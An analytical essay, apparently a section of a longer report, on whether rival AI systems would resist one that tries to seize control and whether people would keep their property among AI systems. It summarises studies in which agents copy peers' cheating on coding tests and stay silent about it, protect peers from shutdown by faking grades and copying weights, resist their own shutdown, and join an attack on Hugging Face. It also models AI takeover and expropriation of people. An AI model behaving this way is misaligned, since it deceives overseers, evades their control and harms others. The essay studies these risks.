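
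## How present AI agents treat a peer that breaks the rules

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take lasting power over everyone else, so there is no record of how its rivals would respond. But researchers have watched AI agents work alongside peers that cheated on tests, faced being switched off or attacked a company's servers. An agent can oppose such a peer by reporting it, warning others or trying to stop it. It can also copy the peer, shield it from people or ignore it.

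### Reporting a peer to people

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether agents inform on one another. The researchers formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose only message the researchers had written in advance. Each of the three working agents had its own short programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no honest program could pass them all. In one task, for example, the code had to recognise leap years, but the fifth test wrongly counted 1900 as one. The researchers added pressure by telling each agent that it had already failed three times.

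In a third of the teams, the scripted peer said in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this. In another third, it said that it had followed the instructions, left the faulty test failing, and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

When the peer admitted to cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user in 90 to 97 percent of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87 percent. The other five models tested mentioned the cheating in 0 to 20 percent of their reports, averaging about 6 percent. So the two Claude models opposed the peer, at least in their reports, while the others mostly ignored the cheating or kept quiet about it.

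Most of the silent agents knew what the peer had done. Agents running on DeepSeek, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models opened the peer's messages 85 to 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened them because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, so its silence doesn't show whether it would have reported cheating it knew about.

The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. An agent that has just cheated has a reason not to mention cheating, so the difference in reporting may reflect general honesty towards users more than a willingness to police other agents. Some mentions of the peer were closer to excuses than accusations. For example, one DeepSeek agent told its user that its workaround was consistent with what two teammates had done.

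Hardly any agents confronted the peer itself. Agents posted in the chat in only nine of the 140 teams with a cheating peer. None endorsed the cheating, and two Claude Opus agents urged the peer to tell its own user.

Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would read the chat. In these teams, 31 percent of agents mentioned the cheating peer, compared with 29 percent in the other teams, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, agents in the monitored teams were twice as likely to break Ozer and colleagues' rule against posting about their own tasks. In most of these posts, agents pointed out the faulty test, so they may have seen the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating was slightly less common in the monitored teams, but Ozer and colleagues had not planned that comparison as one of their main tests.

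One dependable system could make a large difference if a single report is enough. Suppose all four rivals in the five-system example see the defector preparing, and each independently reports it 10 percent of the time. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If one of the four reports 90 percent of the time instead, the chance rises to 93 percent. The dependable system only helps if it isn't the defector, and if people believe its report and act on it.

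### Copying a peer's cheat

On average, a peer's confession did little to spread cheating. Across all seven models, 63 percent of agents cheated when the peer was silent and 66 percent when it admitted to cheating. An honest peer lowered the rate to 56 percent. But the models differed widely, and several did the same thing whatever the peer said. The Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much easier to influence, cheating 78 percent of the time with a silent peer, 98 percent with a cheating peer and 45 percent with an honest one.

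This is partly because GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had usually written the expected answer into their code before the peer said anything, whereas DeepSeek usually tried an honest solution first. Some agents also adopted the peer's justification. After the confession, 36 percent of the DeepSeek agents that cheated described cheating as normal practice, compared with 2 percent when the peer was silent. One Kimi agent called cheating "the team norm", although the team members were strangers and only one had spoken.

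Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams whose three working agents came from different companies, a setup closer to a world of rival AI systems. Cheating rose from 60 percent with a silent peer to 72 percent with a cheating one, but an honest peer didn't reduce it; the rate was 65 percent. Each team's three companies were drawn at random, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which always cheated, appeared in 16 of the teams, so small differences between these rates mean little.

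Agents copied a peer's cheating far more often when they could see its code and that it had worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on similar programming problems. The rules forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Working alone, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, a shared record showed each teammate's previous submission and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

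Vaid then kept the cheat the same but changed how the record labelled it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Agents may copy a cheat because they treat its label as permission, and those that copied an accepted cheat often gave its acceptance as their reason. They may also copy it because the code shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied a rejected cheat. Encouragement from the cheater seems to matter much less, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when it recommended its approach in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 when it didn't. That is mildly reassuring about whether a defector could talk others into joining it, although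 the cheater in this experiment had nothing to offer them.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were planted to always submit honest work. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

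In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. A fresh agent working from the first agent's notes cheated only 39 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test but not the teammate, so it refused to join in but did not try to stop the cheater. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures are much better evidence about that model than about AI agents in general.

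Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the opposite ranking of the two companies' models. They trained small open-weight models until the models learned to cheat, then gave the resulting code to 14 other models as examples. One cheat was a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 52 percent of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85 percent after seeing ten. The newer Claude Opus 5 copied it in 15 to 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent.

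The studies tested different model versions and different cheats. A configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a software project, so a model might reuse it without treating it as cheating. A cruder trick, which ended the test program early, spread less. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 15 to 19 percent of submissions. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may also fail to copy a cheat because it doesn't recognise it or can't make it work. No single one of these studies is therefore enough to conclude that a particular company's models would resist a defector.

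Agents can also help a rule-breaker without copying it. Hu and colleagues found that an AI agent that assigns tasks may favour agents that cheat, because their results look better. A defector that gained an advantage by breaking rules might receive more work, money and computing power from rivals that saw only its results.

### Warnings from honest agents

Warnings greatly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. In the 256-agent networks, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds when the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

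Early warnings worked better. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked it as accepted. A warning in the team chat had an effect, but a note in the record had almost none.

A defector that grew lawfully would have this kind of acceptance until its last step, so rivals that warned about it would be criticising something that markets, courts and customers had already approved.

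Vaid wrote the honest agents into the design, so these results show what warnings can do, not how often agents would give them. Vaid also describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Warnings work on agents that haven't yet decided what to do, but they have much less effect on an agent that has already decided to cheat, and would have even less on a system intent on taking control.

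### Shielding a peer from people

Once people discovered a defector, they might ask other AI systems to help shut it down. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested a similar situation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave eight models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, ordinary office tasks that would lead to another AI model being shut down. In one task, the model had to grade the other's work, and an honest grade would trigger the shutdown. In another, it had to delete files from a server that held the other model's weights. Nobody asked the model to protect the other one, and all it knew about the other was how the two had worked together before.

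All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They introduced errors into their assessments, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, copied weights to another server, or followed instructions only when they expected to be watched. They protected cooperative peers more, at rates of up to 99 percent, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

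A later replication with five of the eight models found the same pattern in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99 percent of the cases where it misbehaved, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification.

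The replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and left everything else the same. The four models tested protected the human about as often as the AI, which is a good reason not to read the behaviour as solidarity among AI systems. Either a general reluctance to cause someone's removal or a preference for colleagues with good records would explain both results. The models may also be imitating patterns in their training text, or applying their safety training too broadly.

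The behaviour also varied in ways that would be unexpected if the models had a settled loyalty to other AI systems. In one family of Qwen models, it was generally less common in the larger ones. More reasoning made it more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

Whatever its cause, this habit could help a defector. If people relied on other AI systems to assess the defector or shut it down, they might get false reports or find that the shutdown had failed. A patient defector would probably also have an excellent record of cooperation, and models in the experiments gave the most protection to peers with such records. But a model that tries to protect whoever is about to be removed might also try to protect people from a defector. The peers in these experiments had done nothing worse than perform badly, so the results don't show which side a model would take if protecting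 a peer meant endangering people.

### Joining a real attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems found a way to contact one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to learn how to fool the program that would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents responded to one another, using about 1,300 transcripts and their improvised message board.

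Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. Many recognised that it went beyond their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One agent summed up its decision to continue as "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. It judged the activity malicious. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

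None of the agents told a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, or saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some agents took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as an authority. This occasionally worked. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent complied. So agents could stop one another from taking a particular step while still continuing the attack.

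Most agents seem to have joined because they expected to gain something. An AI classifier sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get useful information for the others. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, which had been common among some models in public-goods games. The agents overcame the problem of collective action to carry out an attack, and hardly any tried to organise against it.

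This is the best evidence from a real incident, but it mostly concerns copies of the same model rather than rivals. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and were looking for the same information. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which may have made them more likely to accept requests from the board. The transcripts came from agents that had found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although it had taken part in the attack, and they found mistakes in its work.

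*Avalon-M1* describes simulations partly based on this incident, with a different result. As before, all the agents ran on the same model, which the researchers tested repeatedly while training it to work in teams. In one simulation, scripted agents pressed the others to join a cyberattack, but none of the others joined at any stage of training. In the simulation closest to a bid for control, groups of eight agents had the power to revoke a human committee's authority. Across 300 runs, none of the 2,400 agents used it, although about nine in ten considered doing so.

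But reporting to people declined sharply. Early in training, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run of the committee simulation. From the next stage onward, this happened in at most 7 percent of runs. In the cyberattack simulation, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge fell from 77 percent to zero. In a third simulation, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report, and at least 99 percent refused throughout. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68 percent to below 40, but then largely recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training rewarded the team's results but never contact with outsiders, though they didn't test this.

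A rival can therefore refuse to join a defector without doing anything to stop it. In the five-system example, a system that refuses but stays silent still counts as a bystander. Reporting was low in these simulations even though the agents could contact an inspector or the people in charge, so giving a system a way to reach people is not enough if it isn't inclined to use it.

### How far this is from a bid for control

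The table compares what the agents in these studies could gain or lose with what a rival AI system could gain or lose if another system tried to seize control.

| Case | What the peer did | What it cost the agent watching | What the agent could gain by going along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | Admitted to cheating on a coding test | Nothing | A passing result |
| Vaid | Submitted code that cheated | Nothing | An accepted submission |
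| *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | Faced shutdown | Nothing | No obvious gain |
| Wijk and colleagues | Attacked another company | Little, unless the agent volunteered for a risky experiment | Information that might help it cheat |
| Bid for control | Seizes power over everyone | Possibly everything it has | A share of the winnings, if the defector keeps its promise |

The clearest difference from an attempt to seize control is that the peer in these cases did not threaten the agents watching it. If a teammate cheats on its own coding test, nobody else on the team is worse off. These studies therefore measure honesty, imitation and reluctance to harm a colleague, whereas the argument that rivals would stop a defector depends mainly on self-defence. A system that ignores harmless cheating might still fight hard against a peer that would take its computers. Nobody has yet tested this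 with agents from different developers that each have something to lose.

Copying would also have a different effect in an attempt to seize control, because any number of agents can cheat on the same test but they can't all control the world. An agent that copied a defector's methods for its own purposes would be competing with the defector for control. If Vaid's figure of 94 percent applied to this case at all, it would suggest a danger of several attempts at once, not that 94 percent of rivals would join a defector.

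A bid for control would harm people far more than a faulty test, so models may treat it more seriously. The refusals in *Avalon-M1* are consistent with this. But the Hugging Face attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test, and the agents carried on even when they recognised that they had gone too far. A defector might recruit rivals in the same way, by asking for a series of small favours and never asking outright for help in taking over.

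The peers in the coding experiments also didn't hide what they were doing. Ozer's scripted agent confessed, and Vaid's cheaters left their code where everyone could read it. A real defector would try to hide the evidence from its rivals, but these experiments measured how often agents reported a peer when they already had the evidence.

Opposing a peer also took very little effort in these experiments. The Claude agents reported a peer by adding a sentence to a report they already had to write. A rival that fights a defector could lose much of its computing power or be destroyed. Agents that won't write a sentence about a peer's cheating are unlikely to do much more to stop it unless their own interests are at stake, and an agent's willingness to report a peer doesn't guarantee that it would fight one.

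That sentence would be even weaker evidence if it came from a scheming system, because the system could earn people's trust by reporting a teammate's cheating on a coding test without giving anything up.

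## Who is protected by a balance among AI systems

People could lose everything they own even if rival AI systems stopped every system that defected alone. Suppose people hold 20 of the world's 100 points of property, and the systems in the five-system example hold the other 80 in proportion to their power. The systems agree to take people's 20 points and divide them in the same proportion, so each system's property grows by a quarter. Because none gains power over the others, none has made a bid for control, and whatever deterred each from attacking the rest still does.

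A balance among AI systems protects people only if the order the systems defend includes people's claims. Otherwise, the systems could respect one another's claims while giving people no rights, as farmers respect one another's ownership of cattle without giving the cattle rights.

### The case for one shared system of property

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among vastly superior robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country whose people respect their property. If robots used the same law to keep peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned, even if the robots didn't share human values.

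In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why robots might keep such a law. Property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even after human labour had become worthless.

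Assadi's main example of the damage is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent. But a civil war was also under way, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the economy needed. If people no longer did any useful work, taking their property would reduce output only by frightening other owners.

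Assadi considers three arrangements that could leave people unprotected. One superintelligence could own everything, but Assadi thinks a single system is unlikely to get that far ahead. Systems that are much better than people at coordinating could keep property rights for themselves. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. Finally, AI systems could exclude people for being human. Assadi expects a division between humans and AI systems to be less natural if many kinds of AI system develop gradually and work alongside people in the same organisations.

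Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, asked why AI systems couldn't exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that a system that expected to become obsolete would not want a rule against idle owners. Even a system sure of staying useful might worry about a strike. If the best systems did 60 percent of the work, for example, the weaker ones doing the rest might demand higher pay once they had seen people lose everything. Filan objected that the best systems could replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could destroy their own computers first, leaving little to take.

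A little arithmetic shows how much fear would be enough. If people hold a share *h* of all property, dividing it proportionally multiplies each system's property by 1 / (1 − *h*). Suppose the precedent then gives a system a probability *r* of losing everything it has. The system does better to leave people alone when

*r* > *h*.

If people own 20 percent of everything, a system's risk of being the next target has to exceed 20 percent to deter it from taking their share. If they own 1 percent, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough, so people would be safer from this motive once they owned relatively little. But the risk would differ between systems. A system with 10 percent of the power has good reason to think it might be next, whereas one with 30 percent may consider itself quite safe. The weaker systems would have to threaten a fight or a strike to protect people, and each would prefer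 to leave that to the others.

Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5 percent chance of taking some of people's property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one does this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning but thought AI systems might police one another. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

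### Pensioners, farm animals and enclosures

Critics in the online debate about AI risk argue that AI systems would have no reason to respect the property of people whose work was worthless. Defenders of shared property rights reply that the law protects pensioners, disabled people and rich people who live off investments, even though none of them has to work.

Pensioners have protections that people might lack among AI systems. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have elderly relatives they care about. When the Nazis killed people with severe mental illness and disabilities, some of the victims' families protested. An AI system might expect to become obsolete, as Assadi argues, but it would not have human parents. It also might not fear obsolescence if its developer kept upgrading it, or if a successor with the same goals would inherit its property.

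Property owners can also feel secure under laws that exclude other people. Slavery existed in the United States for generations alongside strong protection of property. Enslavers had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves, because the law drew a racial line that protected them. AI systems could draw an equally clear line between themselves and humans. Simon Lermen writes in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that many AI systems might respect one another's property, but people "wouldn't be parties to their agreements".

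Farm animals are an example of a group outside the system of legal rights. Optimists say police protect a weak person but not a pig because only the person has legal rights. Critics reply that this doesn't explain why pigs have no rights. They point out that animals can't resist, that most of their work has little value, and that people want their land and meat. If people's labour became worthless and they could no longer resist, AI systems might have as little reason to give people rights as people now have to give them to pigs.

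Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If mosquitoes could, people would give them fake blood in exchange for not biting. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. Filan countered that animals do, in some sense, understand not wanting to be killed, and that people eat pigs without worrying that future AI systems will treat people the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about that possibility, while AI systems will know that more capable systems are coming. But Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk, who have thought about more powerful successors, are not vegetarian either.

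In England, the most aggressive enclosures took place between about 1760 and 1830, when Acts of Parliament turned land that villagers had used in common into private property. Many people lost their living without anyone breaking the law. Optimists point out that enclosure probably helped farms grow more food, and that all social classes became richer over the following century. Critics answer that most of those who lost their land stayed poor until they died, and that the later gains went to other people. If AI systems legally dispossessed people in the same way, the economy might grow enormously while nearly all the winners were AI systems.

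Enclosure is a problem for the optimistic case because it happened within a shared system of property. AI systems could lobby for new laws, write contracts that people didn't understand, or buy people's land at prices that later looked absurdly low. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly argues that a superintelligence could get people to sign away what they owned. Rivals that had agreed to defend the law would then have no reason to intervene.

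### Poland and Africa

Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages, partly to preserve their own balance. Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick II of Prussia promoted a deal in which all three powers took Polish land instead of fighting one another. Poland lost about 30 percent of its territory in the first partition. It was too weak to prevent this, in part because any member of its parliament could veto a decision. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year. Prussia had allied with Poland in 1790, but it refused to help. It took more Polish land in 1793, and the last partition in 1795 ended the Polish state.

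Assadi argues that taking everything from a weaker group has mostly been worthwhile only when the two sides shared no legal system. British colonists and the people of Tasmania are the clearest case. Three states destroyed Poland despite having treaties and diplomatic relations with it. But many Polish nobles kept their estates, which fits Assadi's broader point that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses also kept their lands throughout British rule. Under a balance of AI systems, people might likewise keep their homes and savings but lose any say over the laws that protected them.

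European powers also divided most of Africa without going to war with one another over it, though Britain and France came close at Fashoda in 1898. Fourteen states, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. By 1914 Europeans controlled about 90 percent of the continent. Ethiopia remained independent by defeating Italy at Adwa in 1896, partly with rifles from Italy's European rivals. So rivalry among strong powers can help a weaker party, but Ethiopia also had an army that could use the rifles.

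These cases suggest what makes a weaker party easy to exclude, and the table applies the same conditions to people.

| Condition | Poland | Africa | People among rival AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong can share the gains without upsetting their balance | Each neighbour took land | Each power claimed territory | Land, energy and computing power are easy to divide |
| The weak can't organise a common defence | A veto paralysed parliament | Many separate states and societies | Competing governments and companies |
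| A clear line keeps the strong parties' own claims safe | Less clear, since Poland was a European state | Clear to Europeans | Less clear if people and AI systems own things together |
| The strong can use what they take without the owners' consent | Yes | Yes, often through forced labour | Not yet, since people run the power stations and chip factories |

People are in a much stronger position today than Poland was. They own the data centres, write the laws, repair the machines and can change an AI system's goals by retraining it. AI systems trying to exclude people would first have to take over this work or find people willing to do it. But people's position would weaken as robots took over maintenance and governments handed decisions to AI. Legally owning a data centre would give people little control over it if AI systems guarded it, repaired it and ran the courts.

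People who take another group's property may not fear losing their own, as the treatment of the Cherokees shows. The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had adopted modern farming, but the United States still took their land in the 1830s. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. But white landowners had no reason to think their own land would be taken next. AI systems might learn to distrust one another after seeing people lose their property, or they might conclude that only people were at risk.

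### A model of trading and taking

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a misaligned superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants something they own, in this example zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing unless someone punishes the theft. People will punish the theft if they would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. If the superintelligence expects them to do so and the punishment is severe enough, it trades.

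Thompson then assumes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, where they expect to lose less. It can avoid this by taking only part of the zinc each year, which Thompson calls skimming. The model has four variables:

- *S*, what it gains in the year when it steals everything
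- *T*, what it gains each year by skimming
- *s*, what it gains in each year after stealing everything
- δ, how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now, between 0 and 1

Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*. Skimming for ever is worth *T* / (1 − δ), and stealing everything is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The superintelligence skims when

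δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, it skims as long as it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

The same condition applies when people have nowhere to go, but in this case output falls because people who have lost everything stop working hard. The superintelligence then behaves like a rational dictator, who taxes people but leaves them enough to keep producing. It might even pay for their health care and education. Thompson applies this reasoning to slavery as well, so people in this model could avoid catastrophe and still not live well.

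If the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until it pays in advance. It pays if it is patient enough and values their zinc more than it values leaving them alone. Oddly, people get the full market price in this case, which Thompson presents as the bleakest, but pay tax to the dictator in the previous one. The results differ because people in the model can withhold their work only in this case.

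Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't move to a rival, and the superintelligence is impatient. Rivals help only by giving people somewhere to move, and only if they compete for people. Thompson notes that people would have no escape if the AI systems colluded. For example, five systems could deter any one of them from trying to seize control and still trap people by agreeing never to accept anyone from one another's territory.

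The result depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, that is, on the superintelligence getting less zinc after robbing people than it gets by leaving them able to work. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence is better at every task, it may gain more by spending its time on interstellar engineering and leaving the zinc to people.

But suppose it could clear people off the land and run the mines with robots. If *s* were then 8 and *T* were still 6, the threshold for δ would be (10 − 6) / (10 − 8) = 2, which δ can never reach, so it would take everything however patient it was. Patience would make taking more attractive, because the robots would produce more than the tax every year afterward. The model is therefore reassuring only while people produce more from what they own than AI systems could produce without them.

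Dillon (2025) argues in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee that people will flourish. People might still find work, but nobody would pay them more than a machine would cost for the same job. If a robot could do a day's mining for 50 cents, a miner could not keep earning more than that for a day's work. The land that feeds the miner could then be worth more to an AI system than the miner's work.

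*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a more hopeful view of wages. It argues that engines replaced horses because the two were close substitutes, whereas AI and people have different strengths, and people can use new technology to become more productive. It also predicts that people will own the AI systems and spend the profits on things that other people make. That may be a good forecast if people own the systems, but it can't show that the systems would let them keep this ownership.

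### How much a settlement would leave people

AI systems that could take everything might still settle with people because fighting is wasteful, but they would give up at most what they expected to lose by fighting. Suppose the AI systems together had a 99 percent chance of beating people, and the fight would destroy 2 percent of everything. They would expect to get 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 percent of the total, by fighting, so they would concede no more than about 3 percent. People would expect to get about 1 percent by fighting and should accept anything above that. People own nearly everything now, so a settlement could spare them a war and still leave them with far less than they have.

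Critics doubt that such a share would keep everyone alive at first. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4 percent of the world's land just to live on. Farming uses about a third of all land today. People could farm more efficiently, but the change would take years. They could try to get a better deal by threatening to destroy what AI systems wanted, but they probably could not destroy enough, because by then the systems would be running in too many places for anyone to switch them off.

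Optimists reply that people could be well off with a tiny share of a much larger economy, and some suggest that as little as 0.01 percent could be enough. For that share to equal today's entire world income, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold. This would take about 35 years at 30 percent growth a year, or just over 13 years if the economy doubled every year. A 3 percent share would need a 33-fold increase, which would take about 13 years at 30 percent growth.

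People would have to survive until then, and AI systems would give up the most by keeping a settlement in the early years. A system that wants to use as much of the universe as possible loses resources with every delay, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. It may therefore want the land and energy that people use today for its first factories and rockets. The economy's value could also grow much faster than the supply of food, so people's rising incomes might not buy enough of it. As the AI systems grew stronger, they would also have less to lose by breaking the settlement.

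The optimists' reply is stronger if AI systems care about people even a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely future in which people never regain control but live very well on resources that are small by AI standards. It says this might happen if AI systems valued people's welfare at least slightly. People could then be richer than anyone alive today, though they would have lost most of what humanity might have achieved with the rest of the universe.

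### What would tie people's interests to those of the rivals

People could control some of the rival systems, which would then defend people's claims as well as their own position. Suppose that people and the AI systems loyal to them hold 20 percent of the power, and all the other systems attack them together. If a fight destroys a tenth of the prize and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, the attack is worth 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, less than the 0.80 the attackers already hold. If the chance of winning is instead proportional to the square of power, the attack is worth 0.85, and people and their loyal systems would need about 43.5 percent of the power to deter it.

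In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander defended the view that property could survive if AI systems followed their developers' specifications. Those specifications would probably tell a system to serve its users, obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board. Other commenters doubted that current training makes systems follow their specifications, since models still cheat at programming tasks. One also asked what would stop a company from training its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense. Equally obedient AI systems would protect more of humanity if people in general controlled them than if a few executives did.

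AI systems that depend on people's work have a reason to keep people alive, but dependence doesn't guarantee decent treatment. King Leopold II of Belgium needed Congolese workers to collect rubber, and his officials forced them to work under conditions so brutal that many died. People who can refuse to work or can leave for a rival have more bargaining power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace human labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people. If so, the protection people get from being needed would fade just as AI systems became strong enough to threaten them.

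People's legal claims could last longer if AI systems relied on them too, though present AI systems have no such claims to protect. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, recorded in the same registers and enforced by the same courts, an AI system that cancelled people's shares would have to convince its trading partners that its own were still valid. Separate registers would make it much easier to cancel people's shares and keep those of AI systems.

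*Dos Capital* lists some of the assumptions behind forecasts that today's investors will go on to own galaxies, including that everyone will respect private property indefinitely, however much a person owns, and that people will still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems reason far better than they do. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* argued that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. People who lived entirely off investments would still have some economic power, but they would depend on AI systems to produce everything and perhaps to enforce their claims.

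AI systems that care about people could protect them even after people had nothing left to offer. How much they gave would depend on how they valued additional resources. If a system valued each doubling of the resources for its main goal equally, and each doubling of people's resources a thousandth as much, it would spend about 0.1 percent of what it had on people. If it instead valued each unit of resources for its main goal equally, and each unit for people a thousandth as much, it would spend nothing on them.

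One caring system could be enough to provide for people if the rivals respected one another's property. Suppose that, in the five-system example, only the system with 10 percent of the resources cares about people, and it spends a hundredth of its share on them. People would then get 0.1 percent of all resources. The caring system wouldn't need the others' permission, because it would be spending its own property, which the balance among the rivals already protected.

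## Measures that would make resistance more likely

A rival that could help stop a defector may still have no reason to try. Developers and governments could give it one, for example by paying it to report the defector or by letting it own property that the defector would take. They could also make conspiracies easier to betray, and train AI systems to have different goals from one another. Researchers have tested parts of these proposals in simulations, but never against a real attempt to seize control.

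### Rewards for informing on other systems

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that people will soon be too slow to catch AI systems that cheat, so other AI systems will have to do it. He proposes rewarding a system that exposes another's bad behaviour with more memory, processing power or physical resources.

A reward for reporting would reduce free-riding because only the system that reports gets it. If the reward is larger than what a system loses by reporting, it does better to report, regardless of what the others do.

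Brin (2023) argues in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* that AI systems can be rivals only if they are separate individuals, so incentives for separate identities come first. Each advanced system would keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core stored in one particular piece of computer memory, although most of its work could happen elsewhere. Customers and rivals would check the kernel and refuse to deal with a system that had none. Brin prefers hardware to a purely digital ID because future AI systems might forge a code that looks secure today.

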